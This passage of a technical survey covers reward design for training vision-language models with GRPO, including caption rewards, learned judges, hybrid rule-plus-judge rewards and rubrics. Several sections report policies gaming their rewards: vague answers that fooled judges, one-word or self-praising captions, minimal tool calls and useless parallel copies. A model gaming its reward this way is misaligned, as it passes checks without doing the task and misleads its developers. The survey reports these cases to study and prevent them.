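Li, Fan and colleagues used reward models to pick one of 16 responses generated by the policy, rather than to train it. They cite an earlier correlation of more than 0.9 between judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench and success at this kind of selection, but found no such relation for their own scalar models. On one set of hard questions, their 2-billion-parameter model beat a majority vote by 10.8 points and their 8-billion-parameter model by 7.2, although the larger model had scored higher on the benchmark. When they retrained the small linear layer on the policy's own successes and failures, the reward model became better at choosing captions, but its accuracy on all VL-RewardBench pairs fell from at least 66.9% to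 61.5%. They recommend testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will score.

### How GRPO magnifies scoring errors

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters most with scalar reward models, because their scores almost never tie. If four responses score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, their mean is 0.715 and their standard deviation is 0.0112.

| Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
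|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 0.71 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 0.72 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 0.73 | +0.015 | +1.34 |

Scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00 would give the same advantages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, a gap of 0.03 between the top and bottom responses means a probability of only 50.7% that the top one is better. GRPO still makes a full-strength update from this small difference.

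The gap could easily be noise. Pan and colleagues note that reward scores can change substantially when only the wording of a response changes. Even if all four responses are equally good, a noisy scorer pushes the policy in a random direction. These pushes partly cancel out over many questions, but they slow learning and make it less stable.

A bias in the scorer doesn't cancel out. Suppose the scorer adds 0.01 for every extra sentence, and four equally good responses have five, six, seven and eight sentences. They could get exactly the scores in the table, and GRPO would train the policy to write more. The bias is tiny compared with a real difference in quality, but it determines the whole update when the responses are equally good.

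Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages stay between −0.015 and +0.015. Zhang and colleagues object that extreme rewards then dominate when the spread is large. A compromise is to increase the small constant that implementations already add to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.1, the top advantage falls to 0.13 for the close scores but only to 1.03 for the widely spaced ones. The right constant depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

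Rule-based rewards have a version of this problem when training normalises over a large batch. In a batch of 256 verdicts with one failure, that failure gets an advantage of about −16. If its label is wrong, the strongest signal in the batch pushes the model towards a mistake. Zhang and colleagues set any advantage beyond ±3 to zero.

### Length, style and weak use of the image

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe two responses to a geometry problem that reach the same correct answer. Skywork-VL-Reward scored one at 5.86 and the other at −15.5, because the second repeatedly wrote "wait" and rechecked its work. On a chart question, it gave 7.53 to a concise correct response and −10.36 to one that listed the figures twice. They interpret this as sensitivity to the quality of reasoning, which may be right, since both low-scoring responses are repetitive. But a policy trained on such scores would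 also learn to avoid checking its work, and an exact-match reward would have scored the responses equally.

A reward model can learn to prefer a certain length even when its training data give little reason for it. In two thirds of Li, Fan and colleagues' pairs, both captions had the same length, and in the rest the edited one was about 5% shorter. Their models still learned to favour longer or shorter captions, depending on model size, and nothing in the loss discourages this.

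Reward models can learn to rely on style just as easily. In another of their experiments, the better response in each pair was a caption written by a person and the worse one came from the policy. The resulting model got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench and consistently chose the captions with more hallucinations. It had apparently learned to identify who wrote a caption instead of whether it was true. The data for Skywork-VL-Reward carry a similar risk, because GPT-4o rewrote many of the preferred responses when an early version of the reward model scored them too low.

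Judges have their own biases. Pan and colleagues report that judges favor text generated by the same model and favor responses because of their position. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the position bias but doubles the number of judgements needed.

A reward model can also rely too little on the image. In 2023, Sun and colleagues had to add captions to help their reward model detect hallucinations. Li, Fan and colleagues reproduced a likely cause by training a model on pairs in which the worse response was always the caption of a different image. The model got 99% right in training but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than it had before training. It could identify the right caption by matching the general topic, so it did not need to check details. The MSRL results are less direct evidence, but training on text alone improved the general category so much that it may be possible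 to judge some of those pairs from the writing. Testing a reward model with the image removed or swapped would show how much it relies on text.

### The cost of scoring every response

Chen and colleagues timed each reward model on VL-RewardBench using one GPU. The scalar models, Skywork-VL-Reward and VL-MDR, each took about 0.22 hours, or roughly 0.6 seconds per pair. UnifiedReward took 0.40 hours. UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that reasons, took 0.52 hours, or roughly 1.5 seconds per pair.

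The gap grows in GRPO because a judge compares pairs of responses. For a group of eight responses, a scalar model computes eight scores, while a judge comparing every pair makes 28 comparisons. At the speeds above, one pass through the 15,616 problems of *MM-Eureka* would take about 11 GPU-hours with a scalar model and about 180 with UnifiedReward-Think comparing every pair. Comparing each response with one fixed response would cut this to about 52 GPU-hours but give a coarser ranking. These estimates assume inputs of similar length, and better-optimised software would lower all of them.

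Joint scoring also saves time because the model processes the image only once per group. Yang and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 2 times for four responses to an image and 3.9 times for four responses to a video, where the visual input is much longer than the text. Majority voting over fifteen samples from R1-Reward gained 5 points on VL-RewardBench, but generating them took about fifteen times as much compute. That may be acceptable for labelling a fixed dataset once but is hard to justify at every training step.

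## Captions and other open-ended perception tasks

A photograph can have thousands of good descriptions, but a dataset usually stores only one or a few. A rule that compares a response with a stored description therefore mostly measures how closely the policy matched one writer's wording and choice of details. The same problem affects any open-ended perception task, such as explaining what a satellite image shows about a city's growth.

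### Three captions of one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a red sofa next to a window. The reference caption is "A brown dog is sleeping on a red sofa beside a window", and the policy writes three captions:

- Reworded: "Near a window, a chestnut hound naps on a crimson couch."
- Invented object: "A brown dog is sleeping on a red sofa beside a window and a cat."
- Incomplete: "A dog is sleeping on a sofa."

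The table gives their scores by exact match and by F1, the word-overlap measure that Visual-RFT++ used for short answers. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratios in the last two columns. Completeness is the share of the image's facts that the caption states, and correctness is the share of the caption's facts that are true of the image. The example uses six facts: the dog, its colour, that it is asleep, the sofa, the sofa's colour and the window.

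| Caption | Exact match | Word F1 | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 0 | 0.43 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Invented object | 0 | 0.89 | 6/6 | 6/7 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 0.74 | 3/6 | 3/3 |

Exact match gives all three captions 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. Word overlap is worse because it gives the highest score to the caption with the invented cat, which copies the whole reference and adds three words, and the lowest to the reworded caption, the only one without a fault. In GRPO, the advantages would be +1.07 for the caption with the invented cat, +0.26 for the incomplete one and −1.34 for the reworded one.

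Completeness and correctness each miss one kind of error, but together they rank the reworded caption first. Nobody has a full list of the facts in an image, so a reward can only estimate these ratios.

Researchers have long used overlap scores as rewards anyway. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) traces the practice to self-critical sequence training, a 2017 method that trained captioning models to raise their score on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions. Overlap scores made more sense for one-sentence captions with several references each, since a good caption was more likely to resemble one of them. For captions of several paragraphs, an overlap score is a poor indicator of which details are right.

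Some rewards need no reference caption. *Re³Cap* (2026) lists one that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, to score the similarity between the image and the caption, and another that generates a new image from the caption and compares it with the original.

### Scoring free-form answers with a reward model

A more direct substitute for a rule is a learned reward model. Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, trained one called ScoreRS for satellite and aerial images. They kept rules for questions with a definite answer, using exact match for text and IoU for boxes, and used ScoreRS for free-form questions. ScoreRS scores both the policy's response ($s$) and a stored reference answer ($s_{\text{ref}}$), and the reward is

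$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-\beta (s - s_{\text{ref}})} & \text{if } s > s_{\text{ref}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward rises and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With the paper's value of 0.2, a response that scores 1 point above the reference gets a reward of 0.18, and one that scores 5 points above gets 0.63. Subtracting the reference's score also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores, which can differ from question to question.

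If the reference outscores every response in a group, the responses all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. Muhtar and colleagues chose this design because they didn't want to reinforce the least bad of several poor answers.

Simpler versions had failed. Training was unstable with raw scores as rewards, and Muhtar and colleagues report that the scores overshadowed the rule-based rewards. This is a little puzzling, because GRPO normalises each question separately. The raw scores may instead have outweighed the format reward, which is added to them. They also tried using a sigmoid function to keep the scores within a fixed range, but learning was too slow, probably because the scores fell where the function is almost flat.

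The final version used 4,000 free-form questions and 4,000 with definite answers. VG-DOIR tests locating objects, and LHRS-Bench tests general knowledge of remote sensing.

| Training | VG-DOIR | LHRS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.34 | 67.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, rules only | 58.66 | 66.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, rules and ScoreRS | 59.64 | 67.21 |
| Supervised cold start | 59.21 | 66.34 |
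| Cold start, then rules only | 62.47 | 65.71 |
| Cold start, then rules and ScoreRS | 64.52 | 69.13 |

Adding ScoreRS helped on both tests, and helped more after the cold start on 2,000 manually checked reasoning examples. But the rules-only runs had no reward for the quality of free-form answers, so the policy also had fewer questions to learn from. Scoring the same free-form questions with a rule would have been a fairer comparison.

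In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to train the VLAA-Thinker models with what they call a mixed reward. Four rules cover counts, option letters, mathematical expressions and boxes. IXC-2.5-Reward, one of the scalar models compared in the previous section, scores free-form answers. A response gets 0 if the code can't extract an answer, so there is no separate format reward.

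They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with different sets of rewards and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | MathVision | MathVerse | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.9 | 31.2 | 22.9 |
| Rules without option letters | 21.5 | 33.9 | 18.4 |
| Rules without boxes | 22.8 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| All four rules | 22.2 | 34.9 | 30.1 |
| All four rules and the reward model | 24.4 | 36.4 | 33.8 |

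The learned reward added 2.5 points on average, although only 3,000 of the 25,195 training examples were free-form. Removing the option-letter rule lowered scores by far more, mostly on the multiple-choice benchmark WeMath.

Neither project measured whether the policy's free-form answers improved. The results are evidence that training on free-form questions with a learned reward can help with other tasks, but they don't establish that the reward model judges descriptions well.

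### Judging a caption against a reference text

A judge model that compares meaning can use a reference caption without penalising different wording. *VCap* (2026) uses a frozen model to compare each caption with the image and score its correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10. The model is instructed to treat the image as the ground truth and the reference caption as extra context, so a caption that says "crimson couch" should not lose points because the reference uses different words.

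A single overall score still doesn't show why the judge gave it, and the policy can raise the score by taking fewer risks. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested this by training the same model on the same 10,000 images with several rewards, all from the same judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that had first been fine-tuned on two million captions written by Gemini.

Their own reward replaces the overall score with a list of differences. The judge compares the policy's caption with the reference, finds each point on which they differ, and checks the image to see which caption is right. It records errors and omissions on both sides, with a severity for each. The main version of the reward is

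$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{E_{\text{policy}} - E_{\text{ref}}}{w_{\max} D}$$

where $D$ is the number of differences, each $E$ is the total weight of one caption's errors, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for increasing severity. Suppose the judge gives the invented cat the highest severity and each omission the lowest:

- The reworded caption doesn't differ from the reference in substance. It gets a neutral reward, say 0.5.
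- The caption with the cat has one difference and one severe error. Its reward is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 1.6/1.6 = 0$.
- The incomplete caption has three differences, all omissions. Its reward is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 3/(1.6 \times 3) \approx 0.19$.

The policy can score above 0.5 by getting something right that the reference got wrong or left out. A second version of the reward penalises the policy's errors and ignores the reference's.

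The table gives average F1 on CAPability, a benchmark that tests the correctness and thoroughness of captions, followed by F1 on object counting and average accuracy on five visual question answering tests.

| Training | Captions | Counting | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.0 | 43.5 | 66.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on captions | 69.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Then overall score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
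| Then overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 61.3 |
| Then differences, policy's errors only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| Then differences, both captions' errors | 71.5 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

Training on either overall score made the captions worse. The reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, with fewer invented details but more omissions of real ones. Giving the judge a reference reduced the damage, probably because it made omissions easier to detect. Without a reference, the judge found 36% fewer invented details and 45% fewer omissions in one model's captions than it found in the same captions with a reference.

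*Re³Cap* states that reinforcement learning for captions still lags behind supervised fine-tuning. In these experiments, it lagged when the reward was an overall score, but not when the reward compared both captions' errors.

Even with the differences listed, the developer has to choose how to trade invented details against omissions, and the best balance may differ between a medical image and a holiday photograph. With equal weights for all severities, the trained model averaged 2.18 invented details and 0.49 omissions per caption. The default weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and a steeper set gave 1.32 and 0.92.

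Three human experts checked about 300 of the judge's labels and found 87% correct. The judge, Gemini, also wrote the reference captions and counted the inventions and omissions in those tests, so a weakness in the model could affect the labels, the captions and the counts.

### Questions that only a good caption can answer

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, avoid asking for an opinion about the caption at all. They measure how useful it is to a reader who can't see the image:

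1. The policy writes several captions for an image, without seeing any questions about it.
2. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads one caption and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about the image.
3. Code checks each choice against the stored answer by exact match. The caption's reward is the share of correct choices.

The questions have to depend on the image; otherwise the reader could answer them from general knowledge. A large vision-language model wrote five questions for each image, and a smaller model tried to answer them with and without the image. Xing and colleagues kept the questions that the smaller model usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. In a test with 20,000 images, training on the rejected questions lowered the average score by 1.1 points.

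For the dog photograph, the questions might cover the animal, its colour, the sofa's colour and what is beside the sofa. A reader can answer all four from the reworded caption by recognising crimson as a kind of red. The incomplete caption gives the answer to only the first. With four options per question, random guesses on the other three bring its expected reward to 0.44. The caption with the invented cat also gives the answers to all four, so it receives the full reward.

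Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with this reward and, for comparison, with two judges that scored the caption directly. The judges were a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedReward and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each score in the table is the accuracy of a text-only model that answers a benchmark's questions from the captions. ChartQA uses charts, InfoVQA uses infographics, and MMStar covers general images.

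| Captions from | ChartQA | InfoVQA | MMStar | MathVision | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 3B | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 22.6 | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 24.5 | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 24.1 | 42.5 |
| Trained with questions | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 23.4 | 48.3 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 48.3 |

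The question reward raised the average by 8.4 points, to the level of a model 24 times larger, while the best judge raised it by 2.6. UnifiedReward gave higher scores to short captions, and the policy eventually wrote only the word "description" after a colon. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the short captions in UnifiedReward's training data. The other judge gave higher scores to long captions, and the policy learned to add paragraphs praising its own thoroughness.

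This comparison favours the question reward in two ways. The test has the same form as the reward and uses a fine-tuned version of the same reader. Both judges were also small, so a stronger one might have done better.

Other evidence doesn't depend on a caption reader. Xing and colleagues used their trained model to write new captions for two existing sets of about a million images, then trained new vision-language models on the old and new captions. The new captions raised average scores on 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one set and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. Tang, Wang and colleagues also ran CapArena, in which a judge compares captions in pairs and a positive score means a model's captions won more often than they lost. The model trained with questions scored 17.6, and its base model scored −6.9. So the captions seem better in general, as well as better suited to the reward.

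One question per image is enough for most of the gain. In runs with 20,000 images, it raised the average on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and two or three questions raised it to 48.5. This is probably because the policy writes the caption without being given the question, so it has to describe anything that might be asked about. Repeating questions with the options reordered also raised the average, from 47.3 with one answer per caption to 48.4 with four, because the reader is biased toward certain option positions and a single answer is a noisy measure.

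### Details that nobody asked about

The caption with the invented cat gets full marks because no question mentions the cat. Tang, Wang and colleagues argue that this happens in training, and show a run in which the reward kept rising while correctness fell. They also tested Xing and colleagues' released model and found that, on average over nine datasets, 66.9% of its claims were correct, compared with 67.8% for its base model.

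*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to video, reports a small change in the other direction. On a caption benchmark, training with questions raised factuality from 79.3 to 80.5 and coverage from 59.3 to 73.7. The two results are compatible with roughly constant accuracy per claim, but a longer caption at the same accuracy contains more false claims. At 80% accuracy, a caption with 20 claims has four errors, and one with 40 claims has eight.

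For video, accuracy per claim did fall. On one benchmark's object descriptions, precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%, while recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8%. Yang, Xing and colleagues point out that some of the unmatched details are real but missing from the references, though they also acknowledge occasional hallucinations.

The reward also encourages length, because any extra detail might answer a question and none is penalized. In the video experiments, over 30% of responses hit the length limit until Yang, Xing and colleagues added a length term, which gives full credit up to 2,048 tokens and none beyond 3,072. This controls the worst cases, but a response can still run well over a thousand words without losing any of that credit.

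*CCCaption* adds a direct check on correctness. It splits each caption into separate claims, and a vision-language model rates how well the image supports each one. The reward is a weighted sum of the average rating (95%) and the question score (5%). Tang, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each part of the reward alone and with both together. They measured completeness as the accuracy of answers based on the captions.

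| Reward | ChartQA completeness | ChartQA correctness | OCRBench completeness | OCRBench correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Questions only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Claim checks only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

With claim checks alone, completeness fell by 9.7 points on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. A caption can avoid misreading text by leaving it out. Using both rewards prevented this drop, but raised average correctness over nine datasets by only 0.4 points. The questions alone also lowered completeness on OCRBench, which is odd because they reward completeness. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

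### Whether these tasks need a learned reward

None of these projects compared a fixed text rule, such as word overlap, with a learned reward by training the same model on the same captions or free-form questions. That would be the most direct test of whether open-ended perception needs a learned reward. *CapRL* comes closest. A language model reads the caption, and exact match then decides the reward. Its result is evidence against needing a model trained to judge captions, but a trained model still has to interpret the text.

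Rewriting open-ended tasks this way is reasonable because most people who want a chart described want the information in it, and questions can test whether the description provides that. A developer writes the questions once, scores captions with a small text model, and can see which questions a caption failed. The method works best when an image contains many definite facts. The gain was 24.6 points on infographics, 8.6 on general images and less than 1 on MathVision.

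The rewriting does not account for relevance, because a good description depends on what the reader wants to know. One published *CapRL* caption of an infographic about Olympic athletes lists their exact numbers of followers, retweets and replies. This detail is very useful when the question isn't known in advance, but it doesn't answer "What is this poster about?" well.

*See First, Answer Later* (Liu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) restores relevance by showing the policy the question before it writes a description. The policy describes only the evidence needed, and a text-only model must find the answer from that description. Because the policy could just write down the answer, the text-only model also checks for this, and any description that gives the answer away gets 0. This check makes part of the reward depend on a model's judgement again.

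The questions also limit completeness. Liu, Leng and colleagues note that any finite text leaves out some of what an image contains, and the question writer decides which omissions count. If one model writes all the questions, the policy learns to describe what that model's questions tend to cover. Tang, Wang and colleagues used four models for this reason.

The reward does not measure tone. A museum label, a shop listing and a description for a blind reader could support the same answers and get the same score, although each would be unsuitable for the others' purposes. A developer could add multiple-choice questions about style, but the stored answers would then reflect someone's taste, much like the labels used to train a reward model.

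## Combining rule checks with a judge

Large training sets usually contain some questions that a rule can check and others that it can't, so developers often use rules and reward models in the same run. They can choose the reward by task, for instance using a rule for mathematics problems and a reward model for descriptions. They can also assess a single response on several criteria, using a rule for some and a judge for the rest.

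### Choosing the reward by task

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of text models, describes three kinds of reward for general tasks. Rules check things like format and explicit instructions. If a reference answer exists but its wording can vary, a language model scores the response against it, which avoids rejecting correct answers over their format. Without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences gives a scalar score.

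Vision-language models need a wider range of rules. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes two models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. Both teams wrote a separate reward for each kind of task:

| Task | *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | *Kimi K2.5* |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numerical match with a tolerance; exact match or a judge for other answers | Rule on the outcome |
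| Reading text in images | Edit distance | Edit distance |
| Boxes | Share of boxes above an IoU threshold | F1, with IoU as partial credit |
| Points | – | F1, with partial credit by distance |
| Outlines of objects | – | IoU of the filled outlines |
| Counting | – | Difference from the true count |
| General questions about images | Exact match, then a judge if that fails | Judge for general-purpose tasks |
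| Visual puzzles | – | Language model checks the answer |

The rules differ because the same answer can be right in one task and wrong in another. The GLM team points out that "43" and "43.0" are equal in a mathematics problem but not when copying text from an image. Their rule for charts allows a tolerance on all numbers except years.

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The GLM reward divides it by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1, so a transcription of a 20-character sign with three wrong characters scores 0.85. F1 on boxes avoids the Visual-RFT reward's bias towards incomplete answers. In the three-dog example, if each IoU counts as a partial match, the single box has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is 0.45, compared with 0.77 for the complete answer.

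A rule and a judge can be combined on a single answer by trying exact match first and sending the answer to the judge only if the match fails. Suppose the rule accepts 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong answers it receives. Together they accept 98.6% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The difference between these two rates, which is $J$ in Gupta and Joshi's formula, rises from 0.86 with the rule alone to 0.94. But the judge now makes all the false acceptances, and a policy can learn which kinds of wrong answer it accepts.

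Some developers still avoid the judge by choosing tasks that don't need one. For the vision reasoning stage of its Nemotron models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used questions about charts, documents, geometry and text in images. It rewarded correct answers, checking them with mathematical, multiple-choice and string-matching rules. It also audited the reference answers to make sure the rules could handle their format. Each update used 256 questions with 16 responses each, and scoring these 4,096 responses with rules takes little compute.

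### What went wrong in mixed training

The GLM team describes three problems in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*. The first was locating the final answer in the policy's response. They tried extracting it with a language model, so that the policy could write naturally without marking its answer. This worked for simple questions but was often inaccurate on the full range of tasks, especially when the response was very long or repetitive. They went back to requiring the policy to mark its final answer, using special tokens because the usual LaTeX box is hard to parse around complex answers such as function calls.

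The second problem was that the policy could fool the judge. After more than 500 training steps in a pilot experiment, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". When asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Both answers are vague enough to be true, and some judges gave them high rewards, whereas a numerical rule would have rejected them.

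The third problem was that a poor reward in one domain hurt performance in others. In one run, the team used a carefully tuned checker for science and mathematics and weaker ones for two groups of general image questions. The policy learned to raise its reward on the general questions without becoming more accurate. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising, and scores fell sharply on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, three benchmarks that draw on those subjects.

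All the domains train the same weights, so a habit that earns reward in one, such as giving vague answers, can plausibly spread to the rest. The team concludes that any weak checker can collapse the whole run. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one illustrated run, but it fits the earlier evidence that errors do the most harm when the policy can learn to exploit them. The benefits of good rewards can also spread. The Kimi team found that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised scores on text-only tests, for example from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

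To prevent these failures, the GLM team recommends testing each domain's reward code on typical outputs. The team also gives only a minimal reward to any response that marks a final answer when the question has no checkable answer. This presumably keeps the model from carrying habits learned on rule-scored tasks into ordinary conversation.

Rewards for tool use created other loopholes. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model to inspect images with tools over several turns. A language model judged whether the final answer was correct, and a vision-language model judged the reasoning. In early experiments, the policy learned to make only one tool call per task, however many the task needed, because one was enough to satisfy both judges. The full reward has a third part based on a target for tool use, which a model sets in advance according to the task's difficulty.

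When the Kimi team rewarded a model for giving work to parallel copies of itself, the model started many copies without dividing the task usefully. The team added a reward for completed subtasks and gradually reduced the weight of both extra rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the overall result.

### Testing a hybrid reward

Technical reports rarely compare a mixed reward with the alternatives. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) makes this comparison on a small scale, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the policy. It uses 21,192 questions from the VLAA-Thinking dataset, of which 16,192 have checkable answers and 5,000 are open-ended. Like VLAA-Thinker's mixed reward, its mixed reward uses a rule for the checkable questions and a reward model, Skywork-VL Reward, for the open-ended ones.

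They also tested a version that needs less compute, replacing the reward model with a text-embedding model of 22 million parameters. The embedding model turns the response and the reference answer into vectors, and the reward increases with their similarity. The scores below are averages over three training runs, and the last column is the average of the three mathematics benchmarks. MMMU and MMMU-Pro test college-level knowledge in many subjects.

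| Reward | MathVerse | MathVision | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| Reward model for every question | 41.0 | 22.3 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 31.9 | 42.3 |
| Rules and text similarity | 40.3 | 23.9 | 67.4 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| Rules and reward model | 40.4 | 25.5 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| The same, with format reward | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 45.1 |
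| The same, with format and length terms | 44.5 | 24.1 | 68.0 | 47.1 | 31.6 | 45.5 |

(The paper labels MMMU and MMMU-Pro the wrong way round in one of its tables, and the table above corrects this.)

Using rules wherever possible raised the mathematics average by 2.0 points over using the reward model for everything, or by 2.7 with the format reward. It isn't clear whether the run with only the reward model also rewarded format, so either figure could be the fairer comparison. The text-similarity version also beat the reward model alone, so most of the advantage probably came from the rules. But Gulhane and Indurthi did not train a policy with rules alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the reward model contributed.

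The length term counters the model's tendency to write short, incomplete responses. It penalizes wrong responses that are shorter than the shortest correct one in their group. If the shortest correct response has 200 tokens, a wrong one with 120 loses reward for the 80 missing tokens, up to a limit. The term raised the score on MathVerse but lowered it on MathVision, and the average over all five benchmarks stayed at about 43.1. The gains reported in the abstract, 16% in mathematics and 9.5% overall, are relative to the base model's scores and equal 6.3 and 3.7 points.

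Gulhane and Indurthi also removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, which is risky when rewards come from two sources. Without it, rule-based rewards give correct responses an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5 when a group is evenly split. Skywork-VL Reward gave two correct geometry solutions scores of 5.86 and −15.5, which would produce advantages of about ±10.7. Open-ended questions could then have 20 times as much influence on the update. Gulhane and Indurthi don't describe rescaling the scores, so the difference in scale may have affected their results.

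*BaseReward* (2025) compares three rewards for training a policy on perception, chart and reasoning questions: a right-or-wrong rule, a learned reward model, and a hybrid that checks for an exact match before using the reward model. The hybrid most consistently gave the largest gains. All of the questions had reference answers, so the experiment is evidence that a reward model can help even when a rule is available. One likely reason is that the reward model gives some credit to correct answers that exact match rejects.

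### Rubrics

Choosing a reward by task works poorly when one response has both checkable and uncheckable parts. *StructVRM* (2025) comes closer to scoring the parts separately. It uses a rule for multiple-choice questions and, for questions with several sub-questions, a trained model that can give partial credit.

A rubric lists several criteria for one question, each with its own score. Researchers had already used rubrics to train text models on tasks without checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, applied them to vision-language models. Its method, RLR³, uses a fixed check for every criterion that allows one and a judge for the others.

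Suppose a photograph shows a station's departure board. The user asks how many minutes late the 18:15 train to Lyon is and what the notice about it says. The board gives an expected time of 18:42, and the notice reads "Passengers for Lyon should use the front 4 coaches". A rubric for this question might be:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Scored by | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the delay in minutes | Essential | 3 | Number check | 27 |
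| Quotes the notice | Essential | 3 | Text check | The notice |
| Explains what passengers should do | Additional | 2 | Judge | Sit in the front four coaches |

Several frontier models each draft a rubric independently, and another model call merges the drafts, keeping the criteria that most of them include. If the dataset has a trustworthy answer, each drafting model also checks that this answer meets every essential criterion, because a badly written criterion could penalize correct responses.

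The draft also specifies how to score each criterion. Six fixed checks cover text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes and points. The box check divides the total IoU of the matched boxes by the number of predicted or reference boxes, whichever is larger. Yu and colleagues don't allow fixed checks for criteria that require judgement. For example, the drafting model can't write the criterion "correctly describes the man's hat" and then use a fixed check for the answer "true", because a language model would still have to decide whether the description is correct.

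### How RLR³ scores a response

One language model handles both kinds of criterion, and it never receives the image. For a criterion with a fixed check, it receives the question, the response and the criterion, and extracts the value from the response. It doesn't receive the target, so it can't copy 27 from the target if the response never gives a delay. Fixed code then compares the extracted value with the target. If the response contains no value, the model returns an empty value, which scores 0.

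For the other criteria, the model acts as a judge. It compares the response with the reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, a scale Yu and colleagues took from their earlier work on rubric-based preference training. They don't show the judge the image because it might then work out the answer and give credit for something missing from the response.

The next step rescales each criterion's scores within the group of responses, because some checks produce scores that are very close together. The notice has 50 characters, so one wrong character gives a score of 0.98 and five give 0.90. Let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores in the group, and $\tau$ a threshold. The new score is

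$$\tilde{s} = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $\ell$ is 0 if $s_{\min} < \tau$ and 0.5 otherwise, and $u$ is 1 if $s_{\max} > \tau$ and 0.5 otherwise. If every response gets the same score, the new score is $u$ when that score is above the threshold and $\ell$ when it isn't. With $\tau = 0.5$, notice scores of 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00 become 0.5, 0.9 and 1.

Finally, the code multiplies the rescaled scores by their weights and adds them up. It then sets the whole reward to 0 if any essential criterion has a rescaled score below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria have rescaled scores of at least 0.5 but below 1. It also sets the reward to 0 if the response is too long, repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages.

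Here are four responses to the question about the train. The notice column gives the score before and after rescaling, and rescaling doesn't change the other scores.

| Response | Delay | Notice | Explanation | Weighted sum | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything right | 1 | 1.00 → 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | +1.05 |
| B: one wrong character, partial explanation | 1 | 0.98 → 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | +0.62 |
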